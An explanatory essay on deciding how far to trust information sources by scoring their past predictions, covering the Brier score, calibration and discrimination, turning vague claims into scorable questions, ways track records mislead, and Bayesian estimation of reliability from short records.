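# Learning which information sources to trust from how their predictions turned out

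## What learning trust from outcomes means

Learning trust from outcomes means deciding how far to believe a source by checking how its earlier claims turned out. Suppose two armies sign a ceasefire and three outlets disagree about whether it will last thirty days. A newspaper predicts that it will collapse, a broadcaster predicts that it will hold, and a newsletter gives it an 80% chance of holding. A reader who knows nothing about the region cannot judge their reasoning, but has kept each outlet's last twenty predictions about similar truces and knows how those truces turned out. The newspaper was right sixteen times and the broadcaster eleven. The newsletter gave percentages, so counting hits and misses is not enough to measure how well it did.

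A *source* is anything that makes claims and that a reader can identify again, such as a person, an outlet, a website, a forecaster or an AI model. Readers need to identify a source to keep a record of its claims. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) compares a learner who knows where each piece of information came from with one who sees only the pooled information, and notes that pooling often hides the origin. If a report says only that "observers expect the truce to fail", nobody can credit or blame those observers afterwards. A *claim* is a statement by a source that is true or false, or a probability that the source gives to such a statement. *Resolution* is when the answer becomes known and someone records it. For the ceasefire, that is day thirty, or the day the fighting restarts if that comes first. A source's *track record* is its past claims and how each one resolved.

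*Reliability* is the probability that a source's next claim of a given kind is correct. The raw counts suggest 0.80 for the newspaper and 0.55 for the broadcaster, though twenty claims give only a rough estimate of either. Reliability depends on the kind of claim because a newspaper with good contacts among generals may be a poor source on vaccine trials. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), a study of how language models weigh testimony, identifies this dependence as a core weakness of any single overall rating. *Calibrated trust* is relying on a source to the degree that its actual reliability warrants. Here that would mean relying fairly heavily on the newspaper's claims about truces and hardly at all on the broadcaster's, which have been correct only slightly more often than chance.

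Even the newspaper's record of sixteen correct predictions out of twenty might not reflect any insight. If sixteen of the twenty truces collapsed, an editor who printed "it will collapse" every time would have the same record.

### The Brier score and honest forecasts

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. It takes the probability *p* that a source gave to an event and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and squares the difference:

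(*p* − *o*)²

The newsletter's 0.8 forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the ceasefire holds and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it fails. A source's score is its average over all the questions, and lower is better. A perfect source scores 0, and one that is always completely certain and wrong scores 1. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) treats that score as no better than chance.

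The same formula works for flat statements if the reader treats "it will hold" as a probability of 1 and "it will collapse" as 0. The newspaper's four misses in twenty then average 0.20, and the broadcaster's nine average 0.45. The broadcaster was right more often than not, but it would have scored much better, at 0.25, by saying 50% every time, because squaring penalizes a fully confident miss four times as much as a 50% forecast.

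(Older figures can look twice as bad as they are. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his score runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly double the modern one for yes-or-no questions.)

Brier was trying to stop forecasters from "playing the system", that is, from announcing whatever would score well instead of what they thought would happen. A *proper scoring rule* is a score that a forecaster optimises in expectation by stating its true belief. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule strictly proper when the true belief is the only report that achieves the optimum. The Brier score is strictly proper, and the algebra is short. Let a forecaster believe that an event has probability *p* but announce *q*. The score it should expect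 is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term on the right reflects how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster's report doesn't affect it. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*. An analyst who believes the probability is 0.7 and reports 0.7 expects a score of 0.21. Reporting either 0.9 or 0.5 instead raises the expected score to 0.25.

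Other scores that sound reasonable lack this property. If the penalty were the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome, the same analyst would expect a penalty of 0.42 for being honest and 0.30 for claiming to be certain, so the rule would reward exaggeration. Counting right and wrong calls has a milder defect. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) explains that this count is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of 50% the forecast falls. A forecast of 51% therefore gets the same score as one of 99%.

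The guarantee applies only to a forecaster whose sole aim is a good expected score. A columnist whose income depends on attention may do better with bold predictions that turn out wrong. Waghmare and Ziegel also note that different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is. Of the two large public forecasting sites they mention, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the penalty for being certain and wrong has no upper limit.

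Scores are also hard to compare across different sets of questions, because some questions are easier than others. Lu reports a Brier score of 0.1352 for o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, on 334 questions from Metaculus. Two earlier studies, using different questions, reported scores of 0.149 and 0.121 for human crowds. The model's score is better than the first crowd's and worse than the second's, but neither comparison is sound because the questions differed. The reader with the three outlets can compare them more fairly if all three wrote about the same twenty truces.

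### Calibration and discrimination

A good average score depends on two abilities, and a source can have either without the other. *Calibration* means that the source's probabilities match how often events happen, so about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance do happen. *Discrimination* means that the source gives higher probabilities to events that will happen than to events that won't.

The plainest case is a forecaster who always states the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. If 40 truces in every 100 hold, someone who says "40%" about each of them has perfect calibration. The forecast for this month's ceasefire is nonetheless the same as for any other, so it tells a reader who already knows the base rate nothing about the single case. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, sets out how the two abilities enter the score:

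average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty here is the score that the base-rate forecast would get, which is 0.24 when 40% of truces hold. It depends only on the questions, so it is the same for every source that answers them. The table applies the formula to four imaginary forecasters facing the same hundred truces. The last two can separate fifty promising truces, of which 35 hold, from fifty unpromising ones, of which 5 hold.

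| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Always says "it will collapse" | 0.16 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Sorts them, and says 70% or 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Sorts them equally well, but says "hold" or "collapse" | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The last forecaster is right about 80 truces in 100, the same rate as the newspaper, but is overconfident. A reader with the record can correct for this. If "it will hold" has come true 70% of the time and "it will collapse" 90% of the time, the reader can treat the headlines as 70% and 10% chances that the truce will hold, and get the same score as the third forecaster. This doesn't work for the first two forecasters, because their forecasts never vary. Someone deciding whom to read can therefore often correct for poor calibration, if the record is long enough to show it, but not for a lack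 of discrimination.

Brier's own data have this pattern. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, rain followed 7% of those that gave a probability below 20% and 50% of those that gave 80% or more. The forecasters could tell wet periods from dry ones, but their probabilities were far too high, and Brier advised them to adjust their scale. In a smaller example of ten forecasts, with rain on three occasions, his forecasters scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42, and even that would have required knowing in advance that it would rain three times.

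Judging sources by calibration alone can make a much worse source look better. Resin re-examined a method for correcting the probabilities that image-recognition programs attach to their answers. Averaged over seven programs on a collection of pictures in 100 categories, the method cut measured miscalibration to less than a tenth of its former level. It also cut the share of pictures labelled correctly from 77.5% to 48.3%, because it destroyed most of the programs' discrimination.

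Some writing on forecasts uses "reliability" and "resolution" differently from the definitions above, in which reliability is a source's chance of being right and resolution is the arrival of the answer. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) recounts that in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy divided the Brier score into parts called uncertainty, reliability and resolution. There, "reliability" means the miscalibration term and "resolution" means discrimination.

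### Three situations

All of this arithmetic needs outcomes, and outcomes are not always available. Which method fits depends on what a reader has instead.

- Answers arrive, as they will for the ceasefire: score each source's past claims against what happened, estimate its reliability from the result, and weight its next claim accordingly.
- Answers are missing but many sources address the same facts, as when hundreds of websites give conflicting birthplaces for the same people: use truth discovery, which estimates the right answers and the reliability of the sources together, from the conflicting claims alone.
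- Answers are missing but people can be asked about one another, as when a panel judges whether a distant risk is serious: use peer prediction, which scores a person's report against other people's reports, for instance through Bayesian truth serum, a method that rewards answers more common than the panel predicted.

One subject can fall under more than one of these. For example, the public will know whether a ceasefire lasted thirty days but may never learn which side fired first.

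### Other grounds for trust

Most trust is based on something other than outcomes. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a layperson could use to choose between two experts who contradict each other: the arguments each one offers, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of interest or bias, and track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these, but a layperson is by definition unable to judge claims in the expert's field, so he needs to explain how a layperson could check the expert's past answers. His solution is that an outsider may be unable to check a claim at one time but able to check it later. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will be able to tell. An outsider can therefore verify that an expert knew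 the answer without learning how the expert worked it out.

Reputation and links are easier to use, since other people have already done the judging, but they can measure something other than accuracy. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) compared PageRank, Google's link-based measure of a page's standing, with an estimate of the probability that a fact stated on a site is correct. Of fifteen gossip sites, fourteen were in the top 15% by PageRank, and all fifteen were in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers also checked by hand a hundred sites with very high accuracy scores and judged 85 of them trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5. That check covered only high scorers, so it cannot show how many accurate sites the method missed, but it is good evidence that popularity and accuracy are separate qualities.

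Readers can judge style and apparent relevance from the text alone, which also makes them easy for a writer to fake. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave language models of that period pairs of web passages with opposite answers to a question. The models mostly gave the answer from whichever passage looked more relevant, and largely ignored scientific references and neutral tone. They chose a passage's answer substantially more often after the passage was given an opening line saying it was about the question, and any website owner can add such a line.

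A reader has little except style to judge an AI model's answer by. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) observes that a human speaker has interests, a reputation at stake and a past record, whereas a chatbot's plain answer draws on more sources than it can name and stakes no reputation on the particular claim. That is a fair description of one answer read in isolation, but a named version of a model is identifiable, so someone who logs its answers and waits to see how they turn out can build a track record for it, just as they could for a newspaper.

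Outcomes are the most demanding basis for trust because they require waiting and record-keeping. Trust based on reputation requires a community whose members know something and don't merely copy each other, and trust based on links requires a map of who points to whom. Trust based on outcomes requires a source that keeps the same name, claims definite enough to prove wrong, outcomes that become known, and someone who recorded the claims beforehand. Goldman concedes that people often lack these. For example, a juror listening to two rival expert witnesses has no opportunity to look up how often either has been right.

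## Building a record of claims that can be scored

Few sources make claims that can be scored as written. Columnists write that a government "looks shaky", and companies promise to transform an industry. To score such claims, an evaluator has to turn each one into a question with a definite answer, and the choices they make in doing so can greatly change a source's score.

Consider an imaginary columnist who writes one December that "the economy will struggle next year". Scoring her takes seven steps.

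1. Choose the unit to score, which could be an author, an outlet, or an outlet on one topic. Here it is the columnist on economics, since reliability varies by subject. A narrower unit gives a more relevant record but a shorter one.
2. Collect her past statements with their dates, from an archive she does not control. The date matters because next year's growth is much harder to forecast in December than in the following September, when many of the figures are out.
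3. Draw a random sample. Someone who picks from memory will mostly pick spectacular hits and blunders.
4. Sort the sample into facts, predictions and promises. "Unemployment rose last month" is a factual claim that a reader can check at once, and the sentence about next year is a prediction. "I will publish my forecasts every January" is a promise. She controls whether she keeps it, so a broken promise is poor evidence about her grasp of economics.
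5. Restate each claim as a question with a resolution rule, which fixes what counts as "yes", whose figures decide it and by what date.
6. Resolve the question once the date has passed, or mark it void if the evidence cannot settle it.
7. Store the original wording, the rule, the verdict and a copy of the evidence, so that a stranger could repeat the decision.

### Choosing a resolution rule

The fifth step is the hard one here, because "struggle" has no agreed threshold. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, gives an example of the kind of question the psychologist Philip Tetlock put to experts: will growth be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher? The lowest band gives a usable rule: "Will the economy grow by less than 1.75% next year, according to the statistics office's first full-year estimate?" The rule names the first estimate because statistics offices revise their figures,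 and a revision from 1.7% to 1.8% would change the answer from yes to no.

Another scorer could reasonably take "struggle" to mean a recession, and someone else might look at jobs. Suppose the year turns out as in the table. Each weight is one scorer's judgment, made before the figures came out, of how likely the columnist is to have meant that reading.

| Reading of "struggle" | Weight | What happened | Verdict |
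|---|---|---|---|
| Growth below 1.75% | 0.5 | 1.4% | True |
| Output falls two quarters running | 0.3 | It fell in one quarter | False |
| Unemployment rises by at least half a point | 0.2 | It rose by 0.4 points | False |

The columnist is right under the growth rule but wrong under the recession rule, and both rules are defensible. *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals from the research organisation Forethought for AI tools that help people decide what to trust, suggests taking a weighted average across the plausible interpretations. It doesn't specify what to average, and that choice matters a lot.

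Say that readers take the columnist's "will" to mean about 80%. She is right on readings that carry half the weight. Averaging the outcomes first gives an outcome of 0.5 and a Brier score of (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09, which looks excellent. Scoring her on each reading and then averaging the scores gives 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.34, which is worse than saying 50% every time. If *p* is her probability and *w* is the weight of the readings on which she was right, the two methods are related like this:

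*w*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *w*)*p*² = (*p* − *w*)² + *w*(1 − *w*)

The left side is the average of the separate scores, and (*p* − *w*)² is the score against the averaged outcome. The gap between them, *w*(1 − *w*), is zero when the claim has the same outcome under every reading and reaches 0.25 when the weight is split evenly between true and false. Averaging the scores therefore penalizes a source for ambiguity, while averaging the outcomes can reward it. For example, a source who said "fifty-fifty" about this year would get a perfect 0 against the averaged outcome. Averaging the scores is safer, although the columnist's 0.34 still depends partly on someone's guess at the weights.

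The 80% was also a guess. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) cite earlier research in which people read "likely" as anything from 0.3 to 0.8. To address this, they asked several readers what probability a document implied, whatever the readers themselves believed, and averaged the answers. Separate raters then researched whether each event had happened, without seeing the document or knowing which way it leaned.

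They tried this on fourteen documents from two commercial publishers, Stratfor and Jane's, and from the US intelligence agencies, which yielded 237 forecast events. Three people read all the documents, and their probabilities agreed fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.70, though one reader's average was 0.71 and another's 0.62. Some forecasts couldn't be scored. For example, an intelligence estimate had described Turkey as determined to eliminate a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq. The readers put the implied chance at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and the two raters disagreed about whether Turkey had done it, so the event got no score.

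The procedure has two weaknesses. If one rater answered "don't know", the other's verdict was enough, so some verdicts rest on a single person. And the readers assessed most of the documents years after publication, when it was hard to set aside what they knew about the outcomes. They wrote down their probabilities in advance only for the 2011 forecasts, which is the better practice for anyone starting a record now.

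### Studies that scored experts by hand

Tetlock avoided vagueness by writing the questions himself. Over almost twenty years, he asked experts to rate the likelihood of three possible outcomes of each political or economic event from 0 to 10. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock et al., 2014) reports 284 experts and about 29,000 predictions. Other accounts give 82,361, probably because they count each of the three outcomes separately.

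The experts were badly overconfident. According to Reason's *Study Finds Liberal Pundits More Accurate Than Conservatives*, optimists gave rosy scenarios a 65% chance, but 15% came true, while pessimists gave bleak scenarios a 70% chance, but 12% came true. These figures come from answers to a researcher's questions. Lehner and colleagues point out that Tetlock did not examine the forecasts his analysts published, and a reader deciding which column to trust needs a record of the predictions made in those columns.

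For *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, five students at Hamilton College in New York (Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues) collected predictions from published columns and television transcripts. They listed 56 widely read columnists and frequent guests on Sunday political programmes, and drew people from the list at random. For each columnist, they read about twenty randomly chosen columns from September 2007 to December 2008. Television appearances contained fewer predictions, so the students read every transcript for the period unless a guest had appeared more than twenty times. According to Hamilton College, the final sample was 26 people and 472 predictions.

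The students kept a dictionary that placed predictive words on a scale from 1 ("cannot happen") to 5 ("will happen"), with 3 for a hedge. Two of them coded each person separately and then agreed on a final list. They dropped predictions that nobody could test, and "if" predictions whose condition never came about. The final score was simple:

score = 10 × (right − wrong) / total

The economist Paul Krugman scored highest, at 8.2. Of his 17 predictions, 15 were right, 1 was wrong and 1 was hedged, so his score was 10 × (15 − 1)/17.

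Reports of the study disagree about how many pundits beat chance. Hamilton College's *Welcome to beat the press* says nine of the 26 did better than a coin toss, while Reason quotes the students' own summary, which puts the number at six. Both figures fit the data, because nine pundits scored above 5, the students' cut-off for "good", but only six of them had records that someone tossing a coin would be unlikely to match. Even a record that good is easy to achieve by predicting things that everybody expects.

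### Handing the work to AI

A team of students had to read hundreds of columns by hand to cover 26 people. Forethought wants AI to do the same job for public figures generally, which it calls reliability tracking. Its system would compile a database of a person's public statements, sample and date specific statements from it, and classify them as factual claims, predictions or promises. A language model would then check factual claims against primary sources, predictions against later events, and promises against what the person did and when. Readers would see a rating for each type of claim in their browser, and a warning beside people with bad records.

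Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. The range is wide because a record might need from hundreds to tens of thousands of claims, and each claim takes at least thousands of tokens (the word fragments that AI companies charge for). Hundreds of dollars is too much for one curious reader, but it is a small cost for a rating that thousands of people share.

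For disputed facts, Forethought's best guess is to let users choose which sources count as authorities, or to label the topic as controversial. The label is harmless, but letting users choose requires them to already know whom to trust, which the record was supposed to help them learn. If a reader chooses a partisan outlet as the authority, sources that agree with it will score well. This is less of a problem for predictions, since rival camps usually accept the same election result or inflation figure.

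Forethought calls the technology more or less feasible today. The best test so far is less encouraging. Kannan, Banafar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?*, studied the documents that 50 companies filed before first selling shares to the public. Human annotators marked 5,066 forward-looking claims in them, and for 1,000 of these they looked in later filings to see what happened. They also sorted the claims by how easily anyone could check them:

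- directly verifiable, such as a product launch in a named country by a named date
- indirectly verifiable, such as "We aim to expand into international markets"
- aspirational, such as "We strive to revolutionize sustainable living"

The columnist's sentence about the economy would belong in the middle group. Annotators were not allowed to label a claim "not delivered" before its deadline or just because they found no evidence. They judged that companies had delivered on 36.9% of the claims, partly delivered on 29.6%, failed on 3.1% and reversed course on 0.7%. They could not determine the outcome of the other 29.7%. Of the claims they could judge, companies delivered on 52% if partial delivery counts as failure and 95% if it counts as success.

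(The State of AI Report, which grades its own forecasts, also uses a "partial" grade. It had predicted that President Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. The order came and the court ruling didn't. A yes-or-no rule would have made that a miss.)

Language models did poorly at both finding and judging the claims. The models found at most 83% of the claims that humans had marked, and at least 82% of the passages each model picked out did not match a human-marked claim. When the researchers supplied the claims, the models' verdicts matched the human ones between 18% and 44% of the time. Always answering "delivered" would have matched 37% of the time. Some of the shortfall came from missing answers, and the models saw at most eight retrieved passages per claim. None of the models was among the strongest available in late 2026,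 so the result doesn't rule out automation. But a tracker's builders should compare its verdicts with human ones before anyone relies on its ratings.

Builders also can't use fact-checkers' extraction tools unchanged, because many of them discard predictions. The *Annotation Tool and Dataset for Fact-Checking Podcasts* (2025) classes predictions as uncheckable, along with greetings and opinions. The tool in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) prompts a language model to keep only specific, verifiable content and treats speculation as unverifiable. It would reduce "John, the CEO of Company X, is a notable example of effective leadership" to the statement that John is the CEO of Company X. Both choices suit fact-checkers, who need claims they can check now, but a track record needs predictions that can only be checked later.

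Claims made in conversation are also harder to record because, as *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (2026) notes, they may be spread over several turns and speakers. If a host asks "So, a recession by summer?" and the guest replies "I'd bet my house on it", a program needs both sentences to identify a prediction it can score.

### How a record can mislead

The easiest way for a source to improve its record without becoming more accurate is to delete its mistakes. A commentator who got 10 of 20 predictions right and deletes six of the wrong ones will appear to have got 10 of 14 right, or 71% instead of 50%. Forethought proposes tracking who deletes statements, but this only works if someone else saved a copy first.

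Some forecasters don't need to delete failed predictions because they publicise a prediction only after it succeeds. Habib (2026), in *We Grade Our Own Forecasts*, describes this as making many confident predictions, showing off the correct ones and letting the rest pass unmentioned. Registering every forecast before its outcome is known, and publishing how many are still pending, guards against this.

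Safe claims are harder to guard against because they are honest. The Hamilton students gave the columnist David Brooks credit for correctly predicting, during a financial crisis, that "oversight [of the economy] will be put in place". They also noticed that Senator Chuck Schumer, who supported Hillary Clinton, sometimes predicted only that the Democratic primary would have a clear winner by a certain date. Forethought would score how interesting a person's claims are as well as how accurate. It would be more direct to compare each prediction with what other people were saying at the time, since a source earns little credit for a forecast that everyone shared.

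Finally, the scorer can make mistakes. HeroX, which hosted a forecasting competition, found in a routine check that its scoring program had left out the first day's forecasts. Most scores changed by 0.01 or less, but HeroX had to recalculate the awards.

WorldMonitor, a website that publishes forecasts of wars, markets and shipping disruptions, had a much worse case of the same problem. It uses fixed rules to calculate probabilities from news and data feeds, and a language model to write the accompanying text. In July 2026 its founder, Habib, published a scorecard with a Brier score of 0.202 over 32 forecasts. He acknowledged that the site had thrown out 92 of 124 resolved forecasts, mostly because their wording was too vague to judge, and that events it had given a 40% to 70% chance happened only about a fifth of the time. On October 7 he added a notice that the figures were unreliable because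 an audit had found errors in the scoring.

WorldMonitor documents the faults in detail:

- The scoring program could not read its feeds on cyber threats and infrastructure outages. It treated the empty result as a count of zero and recorded that the events had not happened.
- It counted some forecasts more than once, and scored some on a later probability than the one first published, which gave them the benefit of later news.
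- It graded some questions on readings taken days after the deadline.
- For questions without a data feed, language models judged the outcome from news articles, which the program had selected by matching stock words in the question. Of 27 such verdicts, 14 had no support in the articles they cited and one more was probably wrong.

False "did not happen" verdicts improve the score of a source that gives low probabilities and worsen the score of one that gives high probabilities. The unread feed probably explains at least part of why cyber was the site's best category in July, with a score of 0.111. The apparent overconfidence in the middle of the range may also come partly from false verdicts, so a developer who adjusted the forecasts to fit this record could have made them worse.

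Some questions could only be answered "yes." On WorldMonitor's disruption scale, a shipping route in serious trouble scores above 50, but the Strait of Hormuz has a permanent base score of 70 because of the risk of war. Any forecast that Hormuz would reach 50 was therefore bound to succeed. The rule now requires the score to rise above 70.

WorldMonitor now scores the probability it first published, and when it corrects a verdict it keeps the old one and its evidence on file. Two language models judge each question that has no data feed, and each model must quote an article that names the forecast's subject. They can answer "no" from a lack of reports only if the archive covers the period and they were given every relevant article in it. The site will not show scores again until it has at least 30 distinct forecasts with verdicts, including five that came true and five that did not. On October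 8, after the corrections, 356 of its 375 resolved published forecasts were void.

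## Estimating reliability from a limited record

WorldMonitor had 19 forecasts left after it set aside the void ones. Many records a reader can collect are no longer than that, and luck can make a mediocre source look excellent over so few claims. A reader therefore needs to estimate both a source's reliability and how wrong that estimate might be.

### Updating on hits and misses

Suppose a source was right about 9 of its first 10 claims. The standard method treats its reliability, *θ*, as an unknown number between 0 and 1. A reader who knows nothing else starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of *θ* as equally plausible. If the claims succeed or fail independently, the probability of *k* hits in *n* claims is proportional to

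*θ*ᵏ(1 − *θ*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Under Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the prior by this expression. That is easy if the prior is a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), whose density is proportional to *θ*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *θ*)ᵇ⁻¹. Multiplying the two just adds the exponents, so the result is another beta distribution:

Beta(*a*, *b*) becomes Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*), with mean (*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

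The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), so 9 hits and 1 miss give a Beta(10, 2) posterior. Its mean is 10/12, or 0.83, and 95% of its probability lies between about 0.59 and 0.98, so the source could be almost always right or only somewhat better than chance.

This calculation overstates the certainty of the estimate if the claims are not independent. Five predictions that depend on the same truce will tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence of a source's reliability than five independent predictions.

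### Borrowing from comparable sources

A uniform prior rarely describes what a reader knows accurately. If similar outlets are usually right about 60% of the time, a new one that gets 9 of its first 10 predictions right is more likely to be a fairly good outlet on a lucky run than one with a true reliability of 90%. Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling an estimate based on little data towards the average of comparable sources.

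Suppose the prior is Beta(12, 8), which has a mean of 0.6 and carries as much weight as twenty claims. If nine of a source's ten claims prove correct, the posterior is Beta(21, 9), with a mean of 0.70 and a 95% interval of about 0.53 to 0.85. The new mean is a weighted average of the source's own hit rate and its peers' average. If the source has made *n* claims and the prior is worth *m* claims, the source's own rate gets a weight of *n*/(*n* + *m*), which here is one third.

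| Record | Raw hit rate | Uniform prior | Prior from comparable outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 16 of 20 (the newspaper) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 11 of 20 (the broadcaster) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The newcomer and the newspaper end up with the same estimated reliability, because the newspaper's lower hit rate is based on twice as many claims. Shrinkage also makes the newspaper's lead over the broadcaster less certain. The probability that the newspaper is more reliable than the broadcaster is about 95% with uniform priors and about 88% with the shared prior.

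A hierarchical model estimates the prior from the data. Suppose fifty comparable outlets have twenty scored claims each and an average hit rate of 60%. Their hit rates have a variance of 0.0229, or a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Some of this is luck, since even fifty equally reliable outlets wouldn't all get exactly twelve claims right. Luck accounts for about 0.0114 of the variance, which leaves 0.0114 for real differences between the outlets. The prior is then the beta distribution with a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.0114, which is Beta(12, 8). If the hit rates had varied no more than luck would explain, the model would have moved every outlet's estimated reliability almost all the way to 60%. In practice, the model estimates the shared distribution and the individual reliabilities together.

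The result depends on which sources count as comparable. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, warn that estimating a prior from past cases is difficult unless the cases share one. An anonymous account that started posting last week may have little in common with fifty newspapers. The way a newcomer argues might help show which sources it is comparable to. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used a language model to score forecasters' written reasons on sixty patterns, such as the use of base rates. The combined score correlated at 0.55 with the forecasters' accuracy that season. It was better at identifying weak forecasters than the best ones.

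### How many forecasts a comparison needs

Probability forecasts hold more information than hits and misses, but small differences in skill still take a long time to show. Take events that happen 80% of the time, and two forecasters, one who always says 0.8 and one who always says 0.7. When the event happens, the first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05. When it doesn't, the first forecaster's score is worse by 0.64 − 0.49 = 0.15. The average advantage is

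0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.01

The standard deviation of the advantage on a single question is 0.08, eight times as large. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time, a reader needs

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.08 / 0.01)² ≈ 500 questions

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. At twenty resolved truces a year, this would take 25 years. Larger errors take fewer questions to detect. If the second forecaster said 0.6 instead, about 125 would be enough. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a similar general formula for comparing language models and suggests using it to decide how many questions to write for a new test.

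Researchers often have fewer questions than that. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), which tested whether language models forecast better after deliberating, used the 202 questions its tournament supplied. That gave it an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, which is larger than the 0.125 gap between the two imaginary forecasters. In one of its four set-ups, different models each held different information, and deliberation improved the average score by 0.022. The study could reliably detect only improvements of at least 0.047 in that set-up, so its failure to find a significant effect is not good evidence that there is none.

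According to MacKay's *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by *δ*, chance contributes a standard deviation of at most *δ*/√*N* to the gap between their average Brier scores over *N* questions. For forecasters who differ by 0.1 over 100 questions, that is 0.01, so a gap below about 0.02 could easily be chance. MacKay won his mathematics department's tournament for the 2010 World Cup, which had 64 matches, by 0.002 over his head of department, who had copied the bookmakers' odds. MacKay concludes that his win was probably luck.

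### Questions of unequal difficulty

The figure of 500 assumes that both forecasters answer the same questions. A surprising outcome then hurts both scores, and most of the bad luck cancels out in the difference between them. If each forecaster answered a separate set of equally difficult questions, the standard deviation of the gap would rise from 0.08 to 0.29, and each would need about 6,500 questions.

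Real questions vary in difficulty, which makes separate sets even less informative. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, gave seven AI models the same forty questions and found that differences between questions explained 85% of the variation in Brier scores, while differences between models explained 0.5%. Across three sets of questions, the share explained by the question ranged from 61% to 87%. Seven models are too few to measure the models' share precisely, but the questions clearly mattered far more.

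A source can therefore get a good score by choosing easy questions. Someone who knows only that a kind of event happens 5% of the time, and always forecasts 5%, will average 0.0475. A very good forecaster of evenly balanced elections might average 0.15, which looks three times worse. Even a shared set of questions can favour one kind of skill. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hypothetical test with fifty such rare events and fifty coin-toss questions. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin-toss questions scores 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate for the rare events but averages 0.15 on the coin-toss questions gets a better score, about 0.10.

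The usual remedy is to score each forecast relative to others on the same question. Karvetski and colleagues take the median of the previous eleven people's forecasts and subtract the forecaster's Brier score from the median's. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) uses the average score of all the systems that answered the question as the baseline. *An IRT forecasting model* uses a technique from school testing to estimate question difficulty and forecaster skill together.

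These adjustments are only as good as the estimate of difficulty. ForecastBench, a public leaderboard for AI and human forecasters, subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. It uses the result to compare current AI systems with superforecasters, people chosen for their strong records in earlier tournaments. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that the superforecasters answered one fixed set of questions in mid-2024, while the AI systems are answering different ones. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the comparison.

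*The copier line*, a forum post that examines the leaderboard's code, adds that the superforecasters' score on prediction-market questions is based on only 57 resolved questions. ForecastBench measures the difficulty of these questions by the squared error of the market price, and the superforecasters beat the price by an average of 0.017. If their forecasts typically differed from the price by ten percentage points, MacKay's rule gives that average a chance error of up to 0.013, so the lead could be luck.

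### Luck among many sources

Comparing many sources creates another problem, because some can do well by chance. If 1,000 sources each guess ten coin flips, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right. On average about one will, and there is a 62% chance that at least one does. A reader who hears only about that source will think it is skilled when it was only lucky.

The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of sources examined. With 1,000 sources, the threshold becomes 0.005%, so a source would need fifteen correct guesses in a row to pass. The count has to include sources that failed and were forgotten.

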